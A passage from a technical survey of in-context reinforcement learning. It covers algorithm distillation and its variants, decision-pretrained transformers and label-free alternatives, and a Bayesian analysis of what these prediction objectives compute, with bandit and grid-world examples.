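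The filter helped AD more when Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the PPO agents with agents that acted at random throughout. AD's gain from filtering in Dark Room rose to 90.7%. Logs of random play never improve and usually have low returns, so the score separates them easily from the rest. This fits the earlier results from expert distillation, where logs without any learning also did harm. In Dark Key-to-Door, though, AD's gain was still only 1.2%. AD's gain was also larger with logs from SAC instead of PPO, at 44.0% on average over four Meta-World tasks and more than 110% on the reaching task.

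### How many tasks, and how varied

A transformer trained on few tasks can memorize them and do well in training without learning from its context. Laskin and colleagues varied the number of training tasks to find where this stops in Dark Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 possible tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks didn't improve on new ones. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved a little over 300 episodes but still performed poorly. The best models were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, or roughly 18% and 37% of all possible tasks. Richer environments have too many tasks for anyone to sample such a large share.

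The largest public dataset built to supply more variety is *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024). It contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world environment. The histories total 100 billion steps in 2.5 billion episodes, nearly 500 times as many steps as Laskin and colleagues generated for their 2,048-task experiment. Collecting them took 50,000 GPU hours. Nikulin and colleagues found that the common in-context methods, when trained on this data, struggled to generalize to new and diverse tasks.

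So a very large set of real learning histories wasn't sufficient, and the result doesn't show why. The tasks may vary too much for one small transformer, the context may be too short for them, or the source agents may have learned too little on the harder tasks.

### How much of the past the context has to hold

Laskin and colleagues trained versions of AD that differed only in context length. Improvement first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. One episode can be enough for some improvement because the context is a sliding window, so when a new episode begins, the window still holds almost all of the previous one, including any reward.

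The paper is not quite clear about which environment this experiment used. The text names Dark Room, where an episode lasts 20 steps, but the plot's caption names Dark Key-to-Door, where an episode lasts 50. Two to four episodes would be 40 to 80 steps in Dark Room and 100 to 200 in Dark Key-to-Door. Beaussant and Mounsif read the result as about 200 steps, which fits the caption. Either way, the threshold comes from one small grid world and may not apply elsewhere.

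A fixed-length context also loses information, because each new step pushes out the oldest one, however useful it was. AD can still work because a successful agent keeps returning to the goal, and each visit puts the goal's location back into the context. If the agent goes longer than the context length without reaching the goal, the location is lost and it has to search from the beginning.

The loss is worse while the agent is still searching, because nothing refreshes its record of empty cells. In the hard version of Dark Room, which has 289 cells, an agent with an 80-step context has a record of at most 80 cells it has ruled out, so it can return to cells it visited a hundred steps earlier. A longer context would solve this, but one ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation to process.

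### Compressing the past

Ma and colleagues published a remedy called Recurrent Algorithm Distillation in September 2026. Their model keeps a short stretch of recent steps in full and summarizes everything older in a few vectors. In Dark Room, it keeps at most 25 recent steps and uses 15 summary vectors.

When the recent stretch is full, a second transformer, the compressor, reads the old summary $z$ together with the recent steps and produces a candidate summary $c$. A gate then mixes the two:

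$$z\leftarrow(1-g)\odot z+g\odot(c+\delta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate $g$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from $z$ and $c$, and $\delta$ is a learned correction. The old entry is kept where $g$ is near 0 and replaced by the new one where $g$ is near 1. The program then deletes all but the last few steps (five in Dark Room), and the agent continues playing. To choose an action, the main transformer reads the summary vectors followed by the recent steps.

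In the first phase of training, the compressor learns to summarize stretches of learning histories so that another network can reconstruct them. In the second, the compressor, the gate and the main transformer learn together to predict the source algorithm's actions, as in AD. The second phase matters because a summary that is good for reconstruction may use its capacity on details that don't affect later actions.

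Ma and colleagues built a test, the delayed bandit, in which a sliding context must fail. The agent pulls the arms of a bandit 50 times, goes through a delay of meaningless steps with random actions and no reward, and then gets 50 more pulls on the same bandit. They trained every model on UCB histories from 1,000 bandits with a delay of 50 steps and tested it on 100 new bandits with delays of 0, 50, 100 and 200.

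Without a delay, all the models learned as well as UCB. With a delay, plain AD with a 50-step context lost what it had learned and explored again. AD with a 300-step context retained what it had learned over a 50-step delay, but did much worse with delays of 100 and 200 steps. Recurrent AD matched UCB at both longer delays, although neither was in its training data.

The 300-step model probably failed because its training sequences were only 150 steps long. Transformers of this type learn a separate embedding for each position in the context, and the embeddings for later positions were never trained. Forgetting doesn't explain the failure, since even the longest test, at 50 + 200 + 50 steps, fits in the model's context. Recurrent AD avoids the problem because its input has the same shape however long the history is. The test is also relatively easy for a model that compresses its history,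 because the meaningless steps have their own observation, which distinguishes them from real pulls. A task in which the agent must work out for itself what is worth remembering would be harder.

In the grid worlds, Recurrent AD earned higher returns than AD with a shorter context. On Meta-World it generally matched AD but did better on some tasks, such as reaching for and pushing an object. It also used substantially less computation (see the table).

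| Test | AD's context | Recurrent AD's recent steps | Summary vectors | Operations per action, AD | Operations per action, Recurrent AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed bandit | 300 steps | 50 steps | 15 | 263 million | 43 million |
| Dark Room | 80 steps | 25 steps | 15 | 145 million | 28 million |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 100 steps | 52 steps | 60 | 203 million | 86 million |
| Meta-World | 400 steps | 80 steps | 60 | 1,840 million | 131 million |

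The saving is smallest in Dark Key-to-Door. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its very rare rewards, which make the useful information hard to preserve.

Recurrent AD is harder to train. On the delayed bandit, it needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, while AD with the long context overtook AD with the short context after 25,000 to 30,000. A mistake in an early summary affects every later one, so training has to backpropagate errors through a chain of compressions. To keep this manageable, Ma and colleagues backpropagate through only the last five or six compressions in the grid worlds and robot tasks. They name training stability as the method's main limitation.

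### Mamba and longer tasks

Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer altogether. They used Mamba, a recurrent network from a class called state space models. In its simplest form, such a network updates a memory $h$ at each step and reads its output from it:

$$h_k=Ah_{k-1}+Bx_k,\qquad y_k=Ch_k$$

where $x_k$ is the input at step $k$ and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices that training adjusts. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the history, rather than with its square, so the model can read a whole thinned learning history. As in Recurrent AD, the memory has a fixed size, but here the network updates it at every step instead of once in a while.

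Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on four simulated robot tasks with episodes of 50 to 200 steps. A two-jointed arm had to reach a hidden point, a longer arm had to push a cylinder to an unknown place, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run at an unknown speed, and a four-legged "ant" had to run in an unknown direction. Mamba's lead was small on the reaching and cheetah tasks and larger on the pushing and ant tasks. The transformer failed almost completely on the ant task.

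The useful length of the context depended on the task, so two to four episodes is not a general rule. In the cheetah task, models learned in context only when the context held the entire thinned history. Models with shorter contexts made one estimate of the speed and then stopped improving. In the ant task, every length worked to some degree, and longer was better. In the pushing task, short contexts did very well from the first episodes, but the full history did better. In the simple reaching task, models with a shorter context learned more efficiently.

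The evidence is more limited than that for the grid worlds, since each result averages three trained models on ten test tasks, and the cheetah models trained on only 15 speeds. Even with Mamba, AD stayed clearly below the source algorithm on every task except reaching. It beat MACAW, an established offline method, on all four tasks, and Meta-Q-Learning, which interacts with the environment during training, on two. Beaussant and Mounsif acknowledge that MACAW had less training data than its designers had used.

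### Building in a lookup

Another approach makes the transformer better at using its context without changing the context's length. Interpretability researchers have found that transformers which learn in context tend to develop induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and attend to what followed it. These heads take time to form during training, and transformers tend to settle on simpler solutions first. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) builds the mechanism in from the start by adding a layer that finds earlier occurrences of the most recent $n$ items in the context and attends only to what came next.

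In Dark Room, the layer looks up the agent's current cell in the history and points to what followed earlier visits there, including any reward. In tasks with camera images, two views of the same place are never identical, so another network first converts each image into a four-by-four grid of codes, and the layer looks for images with the same codes. Patterns of one item worked as well as patterns of up to three.

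On Dark Key-to-Door, a model with this layer came close to the best possible return after training on only 100 tasks, while plain AD levelled off well below it on the same data. Zisman and colleagues report a 27-fold reduction in data, comparing their 750 histories of 200 episodes, or 7.5 million steps, with the 204.8 million steps of the single-actor experiment by Laskin and colleagues. That ratio somewhat overstates the reduction, because Laskin and colleagues discarded nine tenths of those steps before training and never claimed to have used as little data as possible. The comparison on equal data is more convincing, though in Dark Room neither model could generalize from 10 goals.

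The layer also made good settings easier to find. Zisman and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for both models. With 60 Dark Room tasks and 1,000 histories, the model with the layer reached its best performance after just over 20 tries, while plain AD needed more than 400. However, they limited each run to 10,000 updates, and their noise-schedule experiments had used 200,000 to 300,000. Some of AD's disadvantage may come from learning the same lookup more slowly and not having enough updates to finish.

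A control experiment shows that the improvement depends on correct matches. When Zisman and colleagues shuffled the matches so that the layer pointed to the wrong places, the model scored 0.51 in a three-dimensional version of Dark Room, compared with 0.52 for plain AD and about 0.7 for models with correct matches. The layer suits these tasks, in which the agent only has to remember what happened at a given place. Zisman and colleagues have not tested it on more varied tasks, such as those of XLand-MiniGrid, or on robots whose states are continuous measurements that almost never repeat exactly.

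## Decision-pretrained transformers: predicting the optimal action from past interactions

The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues learns to predict the best action instead of the recorded one. Its training data therefore does not need to show an agent improving, and the recorded actions can be poor or even random, but someone has to supply the best action for every training task.

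### How the method works

To make a training example, the program draws a task at random, such as a Dark Room with its goal in one particular cell, and collects a set $D$ of $n$ interactions from it. Each interaction consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The interactions can come from random play, an expert or a learning algorithm. The program then draws a query state $s_{\text{query}}$, independently of $D$, and labels it with $a^\star$, the action that an optimal policy for that task would take there. The transformer $M_\theta$ reads the query state and the interactions and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimizes

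$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log M_\theta\left(a^\star\mid s_{\text{query}},D_j\right)\right]$$

where $D_j$ contains only the first $j$ interactions. The label is the same for every $j$, so the network practises naming the best action from one interaction, from two, and so on up to the full set.

Lee and colleagues pack each interaction into a single token and leave out the signal that normally marks a token's position in the sequence. In most of the bandit experiments they also shuffle the interactions. AD reads a sequence of attempts, whereas DPT reads something closer to an unordered set of facts about the task, such as "this move from this cell led there and gave no reward", so it could not use a trend of improvement in the data.

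The trained model can be used offline or online, with its weights frozen in both cases. Offline, the user gives it a fixed set of interactions from a new task, and it takes the most probable action in each state. Online, the set starts empty, the model samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and the new interactions are added after each episode. Its input then consists of data it collected itself, which may differ from its training data.

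### Where the labels come from

In simulated tasks, the labels are often easy to obtain. For a bandit, the machine with the highest mean is known from how the task was generated. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues used the simple rule of moving up or down until level with the goal, then left or right. In Miniworld, a three-dimensional room with a coloured box in each corner, the rule was to turn until the correct box was within 15 degrees of straight ahead and then walk forward.

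If no rule gives the optimal action, a trained reinforcement learning agent can supply the labels. Lee and colleagues trained a separate PPO agent on each of 80 Dark Room goals for 1,000 episodes and used the resulting policies to label actions. With contexts from the PPO agents' logs, DPT did as well as with exact labels. With contexts from random play and PPO labels, it did slightly worse in some settings.

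This takes as much computation as collecting data for AD, since both need a reinforcement learning run per training task. However, it allows a fairly direct comparison of the two objectives on the same PPO runs, and DPT did better than AD. But Lee and colleagues gave AD a context of only one 100-step episode, while Laskin and colleagues had needed two to four episodes for near-optimal learning. Some of DPT's lead may therefore be due to AD's short context.

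*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a theoretical analysis of supervised pretraining, allows labels that are easier to obtain. The labeller can estimate the best action from the whole recorded trajectory, while the model sees only the part before the current step. In a bandit log of 200 pulls, for example, the label could be the machine with the highest average reward over all 200. These labels can be wrong when the log is short or includes only a few pulls of some machines.

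### Bandit experiments

Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 32-dimensional embeddings, on 100,000 examples from five-armed bandits. Each arm's mean reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and its rewards varied around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. The contexts held up to 500 pulls. Some had a fairly even mix of arms, while others had mostly one arm, which was no more likely to be the best than any other.

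They compared DPT with four hand-designed rules on 200 new bandits: UCB, Thompson sampling, the empirical mean and the lower confidence bound (LCB). The empirical mean rule picks the machine with the best average so far. LCB subtracts the bonus that UCB adds, which makes it cautious about machines with few pulls. This caution is useful offline, where a machine may look good because of two or three lucky payoffs and the learner cannot pull it again to check.

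Offline, DPT clearly beat the empirical mean and LCB and matched Thompson sampling. Online, it matched both UCB and Thompson sampling in cumulative regret over 500 pulls, although nothing in its training had rewarded exploration. Lee and colleagues also changed the reward noise to 0 and to 0.5, levels absent from training, and DPT's final regret held up about as well as Thompson sampling's. DPT also did well when each machine gave a reward of either 0 or 1, even though every training reward had come from a normal distribution. These changes are fairly mild, since there were still five machines with means between 0 and 1, and rewards of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

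LCB's poor offline result depends on how Lee and colleagues built the data. Real logs often come from people or programs that already know something, so a machine that was chosen often is probably a good one. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on contexts biased towards the best machine. On new logs of that kind, it behaved like LCB, while the original DPT still behaved like Thompson sampling. The models learned how cautious to be from their training data, but the original did not adjust when the logs changed.

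In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used a linear bandit, in which each machine $a$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(a)$, its features, and each task has a hidden list $\theta_\tau$. The machine's mean reward is the inner product $\langle\theta_\tau,\phi(a)\rangle$. Two machines with similar features therefore have similar mean rewards in every task, so pulling one gives information about the other. The experiment had ten machines with two features each, and DPT never saw the features. The contexts came from ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores this structure and treats each machine as unrelated to the others.

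DPT had much lower regret than the Thompson sampling that generated its data, and it came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features. So it did not simply copy the exploration in its contexts. However, its training labels identified the true best machine, information that was unavailable to Thompson sampling. The ten machines also kept the same features across the million training examples and the tests, so the model had ample opportunity to learn which machines give similar rewards. A new set of machines would presumably require new training.

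### Why predicting the best action leads to exploration

The training loss penalizes wrong predictions but does not reward gathering information. The model explores because of how it learns to predict when the context does not determine the optimal action. Suppose many training examples share the same query and context but come from different tasks, so their labels differ. The average loss on them is lowest when the model gives each action a probability equal to the share of examples with that label. A model that fits its training data well therefore spreads probability across actions as much as the evidence warrants, and sampling from its predictions can lead it to try different actions.

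A small invented family of bandits shows the effect. Machine 1 always pays 0.5. Machine 2 pays 1 with probability 0.9 in 30% of tasks and with probability 0.1 in the rest, and otherwise nothing. With an empty context, machine 2 is the right label in 30% of examples, so a perfectly fitted model gives it a probability of 0.3. If the model samples its actions, it tries machine 2 on about the third or fourth pull. If machine 2 pays, the probability rises to

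$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1}\approx0.79$$

and if it does not, the probability falls to about 0.05. Exploration fades as the evidence comes in, without any schedule or bonus.

If the model always took the most probable action here, it would pull machine 1 forever, because those pulls would teach it nothing. Its regret over 100 pulls would be 40 in the 30% of tasks where machine 2 is good, or 12 on average, while sampling has an expected regret of less than 2. Lee and colleagues therefore sample actions online and take the most probable action offline, where there is no need to explore. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, DPT's sampling is equivalent to posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tests this claim.

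When it explores this way, the model tries only actions that might be the best, so it misses actions that are useful only for the information they give. In the eleven-machine task of Wang and colleagues, the reward-trained network learned to pull the eleventh machine first because its payout identifies the good one among the others. Because the eleventh machine is never the best action, it is never the correct label, and a perfectly fitted DPT would give it a probability of zero. DPT would instead try the other ten machines one by one and need 5.5 pulls on average to find the good one, compared with two for the reward-trained network.

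Longer episodes raise another difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' Dark Room, a 10 by 10 grid, the model samples a new action at every step, and the current episode does not enter the context until it ends. Suppose the context is empty and the agent stands in the left-hand column, with five rows below it and four above. The labels are then "down" in about 50% of examples, "up" in 40% and "right" in 9%. A perfectly fitted model would drift up and down around the middle rows in its first episode, because it has no memory of which goal it was heading for. Cells without reward affect the probabilities only from the second episode on. The version of DPT in the paper's theoretical analysis also reads the moves made so far in the episode, so it can keep heading for the same goal. Lee and colleagues describe the version in their experiments as a convenient approximation.

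### Unseen goals and unseen dynamics

DPT still searched Dark Room well in practice. Lee and colleagues trained it on 80 of the 100 possible goals, with contexts of 100 random steps, and tested it on the other 20. Offline, with contexts of random play that had earned an average of 1.1, it earned 61.5. An agent that walked straight to the goal would earn about 90 on an average task. If the context contained a visit to the goal, DPT took a direct path there. Random play often misses the goal, and no method could then identify the goal from the context, which probably accounts for much of the shortfall. With expert contexts, DPT was nearly optimal. AD also did well with expert contexts but worse with random ones. This fits its training, in which it learned to do somewhat better than the policy in its context, not to jump to the best one.

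Online, DPT solved the new tasks faster than AD on average and reached a higher final return than RL², although RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes and DPT had forty. PPO, which learned each task from scratch, made no significant progress in forty episodes.

To test new dynamics, Lee and colleagues fixed the goal in a corner and scrambled the controls, so that "left" might move the agent up. They held out 20 of the 120 possible arrangements of the five actions. Given 100 recorded steps, DPT inferred the controls every time and achieved a return of 83, the best possible. Online, it became nearly optimal within one episode. This change is more demanding than a new goal because the agent has to infer what its actions do. But the held-out arrangements come from the same small family as the training ones, and trying each action once is enough to identify them.

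In Miniworld, DPT worked from camera images and learned faster online than AD and RL². The experiment didn't test new tasks, because the room has only four possible targets and all four appeared in training. Lee and colleagues also trained DPT on expert demonstrations of two Dark Room tasks and then tested it on a third. DPT combined parts of the two demonstrated routes into a path to the new goal. They illustrate this with a single path, so it is more an example than a measurement.

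### Where the method breaks

The main obstacle to using DPT is obtaining optimal-action labels. Zisman and colleagues point out that computing the optimal policy is intractable in sufficiently complex environments, and their own noise-schedule method also starts from a good policy. In the filtering experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues tested DPT only on the four Dark Room-type tasks, because optimal labels are typically unavailable in environments such as Meta-World.

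The choice of query states also affects how well a DPT performs. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, trained a DPT on Miniworld with optimal-action labels only for states that already appeared in the context, and it performed poorly online. A labeller who can name the best action in any state can provide training labels across the whole task, while a log of one agent's path covers much less of it.

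The other weakness is in handling tasks outside the training family. If goals in training lie only in the left half of a room, a perfectly fitted model gives no weight to a goal on the right. After repeated failure on the left, its context would be one that no training task could have produced, and its output would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Experiments by Lee and colleagues give some reason for optimism about small departures from the training tasks, such as noisier rewards, but they do not go much further.

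### Training without optimal labels

Dong and colleagues replace the optimal label with the action that the recorded agent took and vary how much each action counts. The loss for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$-\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log \pi(a\mid s,D)$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action is than the recorded policy's average in that state, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the advantage affects the action's weight. With the paper's setting of $\eta=1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. The advantages are unknown beforehand, and a single log is too short to estimate them reliably, so two further transformers learn to estimate them from the earlier part of each log. Training on the logs of all the tasks lets them use what those logs have in common.

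The resulting model is the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT). On linear bandits with 20 machines, it did about as well online as Thompson sampling and UCB, and slightly worse than DPT. In Dark Room, its training data had an average return below 30% of the optimum. On 20 new goals, it started behind DPT and AD online but soon overtook both. The same network trained without the weights did poorly. On a Meta-World reaching task and a simulated running robot, DIT beat AD but did worse than DPT, with a wider gap on Meta-World. Each of these two tests used only five held-out tasks.

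The weights can only amplify differences already in the data. The policy that minimizes this loss multiplies the recorded policy's probability for each action by the weight and rescales. Under random play in a room with one rewarding cell, the next move makes almost no difference to the return unless the goal is near, so the weights would be close to 1 and the model would learn to act at random. Dong and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a model could infer near-optimal actions from random trajectories alone.

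Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, get labels from random play with a method called State-Action Distillation. For a randomly chosen state, their program tries every action and follows each with a fixed number of random steps. The action that reaches the goal soonest becomes the label, and if none reaches it, the program draws another state. In a bandit, the program pulls machines at random until each has enough pulls, then labels the one with the highest average reward. The rest of the training follows DPT. The method needs no trained policy, but the environment must be able to start from any chosen state.

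It also assumes that the best action when followed by random play is also the best when followed by optimal play. Chen and Paternain prove this for grid worlds with a single goal and note that it can fail with two. For example, one action might lead to a certain reward of 1, and another to a reward of 3 only if the next two moves are both correct, with five options for each. If those moves are random, the second action is worth only 3/25 = 0.12 on average, so the label would wrongly be the first action.

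Chen and Paternain report that the method beat DIT, the best of its rivals, by an average of 236% offline and 135% online across two bandits, two Dark Rooms and Miniworld. The online margins in the three navigation tasks were smaller, between 22% and 42%. All the rivals also trained on random-policy data, which gives AD no improvement to imitate and DPT no correct labels. The large margins therefore apply to settings where only random data is available, and don't show that the method would beat a DPT trained on correct labels.

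A third approach gives up predicting actions altogether. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a transformer to estimate $\hat Q$, the total future reward after each action, given the history so far. The target for step $t$ is

$$y_t=r_t+\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a',D_t)$$

that is, the reward received plus the model's own estimate of the best that can follow. This is the standard target of Q-learning, the method behind DQN. A bad recorded action does no harm as a label here, because the model learns what the action led to and is under no pressure to repeat it. At test time the model simply takes the action with the highest estimate. In principle, such a model could learn to pull the eleventh machine in the task above, since the estimate for a pull includes what the model can do with the clue afterwards.

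On linear bandits, the method beat a transformer that predicted the recorded actions, both with random data and with data from LinUCB. This comparison did not include DPT, which is trained to predict optimal actions. In Dark Room, the model earned 14.5 after training on random data and 18.3 after training on expert data. Without the context, it earned less than 0.4 in either case. Lin and colleagues also found cases in which random data gave better results than expert data, which they attribute to random play covering more states and actions. Their guarantees require the data to include the actions an optimal policy would take, and in their tests the model still overestimated some actions that the data did not support. Training on expert data in Dark Key-to-Door was difficult because rewards are rare.

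Even the rewards may be unnecessary. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two machines and is told only which one won. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a transformer trained on 100,000 sets of such comparisons, with the machines chosen uniformly at random. On new problems, it reduced regret considerably faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong hand-designed algorithm for this setting. It was still faster when the comparisons in its context came from less uniform policies or from Double Thompson Sampling itself.

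## What exact prediction would compute: Bayesian inference about the task

A prediction loss determines what a perfect network would output, but not how it would compute that output. For DPT, Lee and colleagues derived this output and found that it matches posterior sampling, an established reinforcement learning method. The derivation uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible task (the prior) and reweights these probabilities by how well each task predicts the data, giving the posterior.

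The link between prediction and Bayesian inference predates DPT. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the best forecast of the probability of heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After one toss that lands heads, the forecast is 2/3. The researchers trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses without giving it this rule, and its memory states were arranged much like the grid of head and tail counts the rule uses.

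### Two machines

Suppose there are two slot machines and two equally common tasks. In task A, machine 1 pays with probability 0.8 and machine 2 with probability 0.2. In task B, the probabilities are reversed. If the context holds one successful pull of machine 1, the posterior probability of task A is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

After two successes on machine 1, the probability of task A is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. After a success and a failure on machine 1, it returns to 0.5, because that record has the same probability, 0.8 × 0.2, under both tasks. A failure on machine 2 is as strong evidence for task A as a success on machine 1.

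Machine 1 is the correct label in task A and machine 2 in task B. A perfect DPT would therefore pull machine 1 with probability 0.8 after one success, 0.94 after two, and 0.5 after a success and a failure. Posterior sampling would do the same, since it draws task A with those probabilities and then plays the best machine for the task it drew.

A network can produce these numbers without representing the tasks. Let $x$ be the number of results that favour machine 1 minus the number that favour machine 2. The correct probability is then $4^x/(1+4^x)$, which takes only a count and a softmax. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes a pretrained transformer as implicitly building a posterior, sampling a task from it and following that task's optimal policy. However, the proof it cites concerns only the output probabilities, so it is not evidence that a network carries out these steps.

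Posterior sampling also doesn't maximize reward in this game. The first pull points to the better machine 80% of the time, so a player who always follows the evidence chooses correctly on the second pull with probability 0.8. For a posterior sampler, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Its extra exploration doesn't help because both machines give the same information. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that a network trained to predict expert actions is optimal for the prediction loss, but not for reward.

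### The theorem for DPT

For any family of tasks, the perfect prediction is the average of the optimal policies, weighted by the posterior:

$$M_\theta(a\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^\star_\tau(a\mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the context, $s$ the current state and $\pi^\star_\tau$ the optimal policy for task $\tau$. In a bandit, this is posterior sampling, but in longer episodes a posterior sampler also keeps the same sampled task until the episode ends.

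Lee and colleagues therefore analyse the version of DPT that also reads the current episode. In training, the actions in that episode come from the optimal policy for the same task as the label. At test time they are the model's own actions, but the model still treats them as optimal. Suppose its first move in a Dark Room is down. Under the labelling rule, down is correct only if the goal is in a lower row, so the model stops giving weight to goals above it and keeps going down. When the episode ends, the moves join the main context, where they no longer count as evidence of the goal's location.

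The theorem states that this model and a posterior sampler with the training tasks as its prior produce any given sequence of states and actions with the same probability. Lee and colleagues prove it by induction on the steps of an episode. They assume that the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities for every state and context, that training covers every context that could arise, and that whoever chose the actions in the training contexts had no private knowledge of the task.

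The exact fit is the least realistic of these assumptions. To justify it, Lee and colleagues cite a bound on the average squared error of the model's probabilities that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ training examples. But the average is over training contexts, so the error could still be large on contexts that are rare in training. When the model acts online, it builds its own contexts, which may be these rare ones.

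With the theorem, DPT inherits the known guarantees for posterior sampling. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and random training contexts, the expected regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\mathcal{C}\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a bandit, where $S=H=1$, this gives the optimal rate of $\sqrt{AK}$. The constant $\mathcal{C}$ limits how much more common any task may be at test time than in training. If a test task never occurs in training, no finite $\mathcal{C}$ exists and the bound is empty.

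The held-out goals in Dark Room are such tasks, so DPT's success in finding them comes from how the network generalizes, which the theorem doesn't address.

In linear bandits, where each machine has $d$ features, the bound is of order $d\sqrt{K}$, compared with $\sqrt{AK}$ for Thompson sampling that ignores the features. This fits the experiment in which DPT had lower regret than the Thompson sampling in its training data. Ignoring constants and the shared factor $\sqrt{K}$, the bounds are 2 and about 3.2 for that experiment, which had ten machines with two features each, but they would be 2 and about 32 for a thousand such machines.

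### When the demonstrator knows the answer

Lee and colleagues call a context "compliant" if its actions depend only on what the context already shows. Random play, Thompson sampling and PPO all meet this condition. A perfect DPT would be the same no matter which of them produced its contexts, as long as they cover the same possible contexts. An expert who knows the task does not meet the condition, because the expert's choices themselves reveal something about the task.

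In the two-machine game, suppose the demonstrator knows which machine is better and pulls it 90% of the time. Each pull of machine 1 then multiplies the odds of task A by nine, even before accounting for the pull's result. The table compares the correct probability that machine 1 is better under each kind of demonstrator.

| Context | Demonstrator has no private knowledge | Demonstrator knows the task |
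|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success on machine 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| One failure on machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Two failures on machine 1 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| A success and a failure on machine 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The predictions in both columns are correct for their own data. The right-hand column explains why the DPT that Lee and colleagues trained on expert-biased contexts behaved like LCB, which also favours machines with many pulls. But when the model chooses the pulls itself online, it would treat its own guesses as an expert's choices. After two failures on machine 1, it would be 84% sure that machine 1 is better.

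Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They simulated a bandit with five machines, in which an expert pulls the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A pull therefore multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is best, relative to any other, by six, while a failure divides them by only three, so even a failed pull doubles the odds.

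In three runs of twenty pulls each, an imitator acted on the exact predictions of this model, counting its own pulls as evidence about the task. It settled on the wrong machine in two of the runs. Another imitator, whose strategy is Thompson sampling, counted only the rewards as evidence and settled on the best machine in all three.

Training can avoid this delusion by letting the learner choose the actions in its own history while an expert who knows the task supplies the label at each step. The expert's actions then never appear in the history, so the learner cannot learn to read its own actions as the expert's. DPT also keeps the two separate, since it takes its labels from the optimal policy and its contexts from a policy without private knowledge. Ortega and colleagues consider training such a learner from expert recordings alone an open problem. They add that the delusion does little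 harm if the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

The noise-schedule data of Zisman and colleagues also come from a demonstrator with information about the goal, yet their transformer explored and improved. The schedule may explain why. Each record starts with purely random moves, which contain no information about the goal, so a network that can identify the early part of a record should learn to ignore the moves there and use the rewards. Expert distillation has no random phase, which may be another reason it failed. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

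### The same derivation for algorithm distillation

Ma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AD. Let $x_t$ be the learning history up to step $t$, including the current observation, and let $\phi$ be the source algorithm. With unlimited data, the network that minimizes the AD loss outputs the true probability of the source algorithm's next action, which they expand over the possible tasks $M$:

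$$\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t\mid x_t)=\sum_M P_\phi(M\mid x_t)\,P_\phi(a_t\mid x_t,M)$$

They conclude that AD learns a posterior sampling policy, which infers the task from the history and then acts as the source algorithm would on that task.

The equation is correct, but their own definitions leave little for the inference to do. They define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a map from the history to action probabilities, $\phi(a_t\mid x_t)$, so the algorithm doesn't know the task either. Once the history is given, the task makes no difference to the next action, and $P_\phi(a_t\mid x_t,M)=\phi(a_t\mid x_t)$ for every $M$. This factor moves outside the sum, and the posterior probabilities that remain add up to one:

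$$\pi_{\theta^*}(a_t\mid x_t)=\phi(a_t\mid x_t)\sum_M P_\phi(M\mid x_t)=\phi(a_t\mid x_t)$$

If the whole history is visible, a perfect AD model reproduces the source algorithm. If that algorithm trains a neural network, the log doesn't show the network's random starting weights, so a perfect predictor would have to average over them. This requires inference about the learner but not about the task, because, given the actions in the log, the environment's responses don't depend on those weights.

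AD and DPT act differently in the two-machine game. Suppose an AD model trains on complete UCB logs, and the first pull of machine 1 pays. UCB always tries an untested machine next, so a perfect AD model pulls machine 2, while a perfect DPT pulls machine 1 with probability 0.8. If task A were nine times as common as task B, the DPT's probability would rise to 0.97, but the AD model would still pull machine 2. In AD's delayed bandit experiment, models trained on UCB logs matched UCB when there was no delay, which fits this reading.

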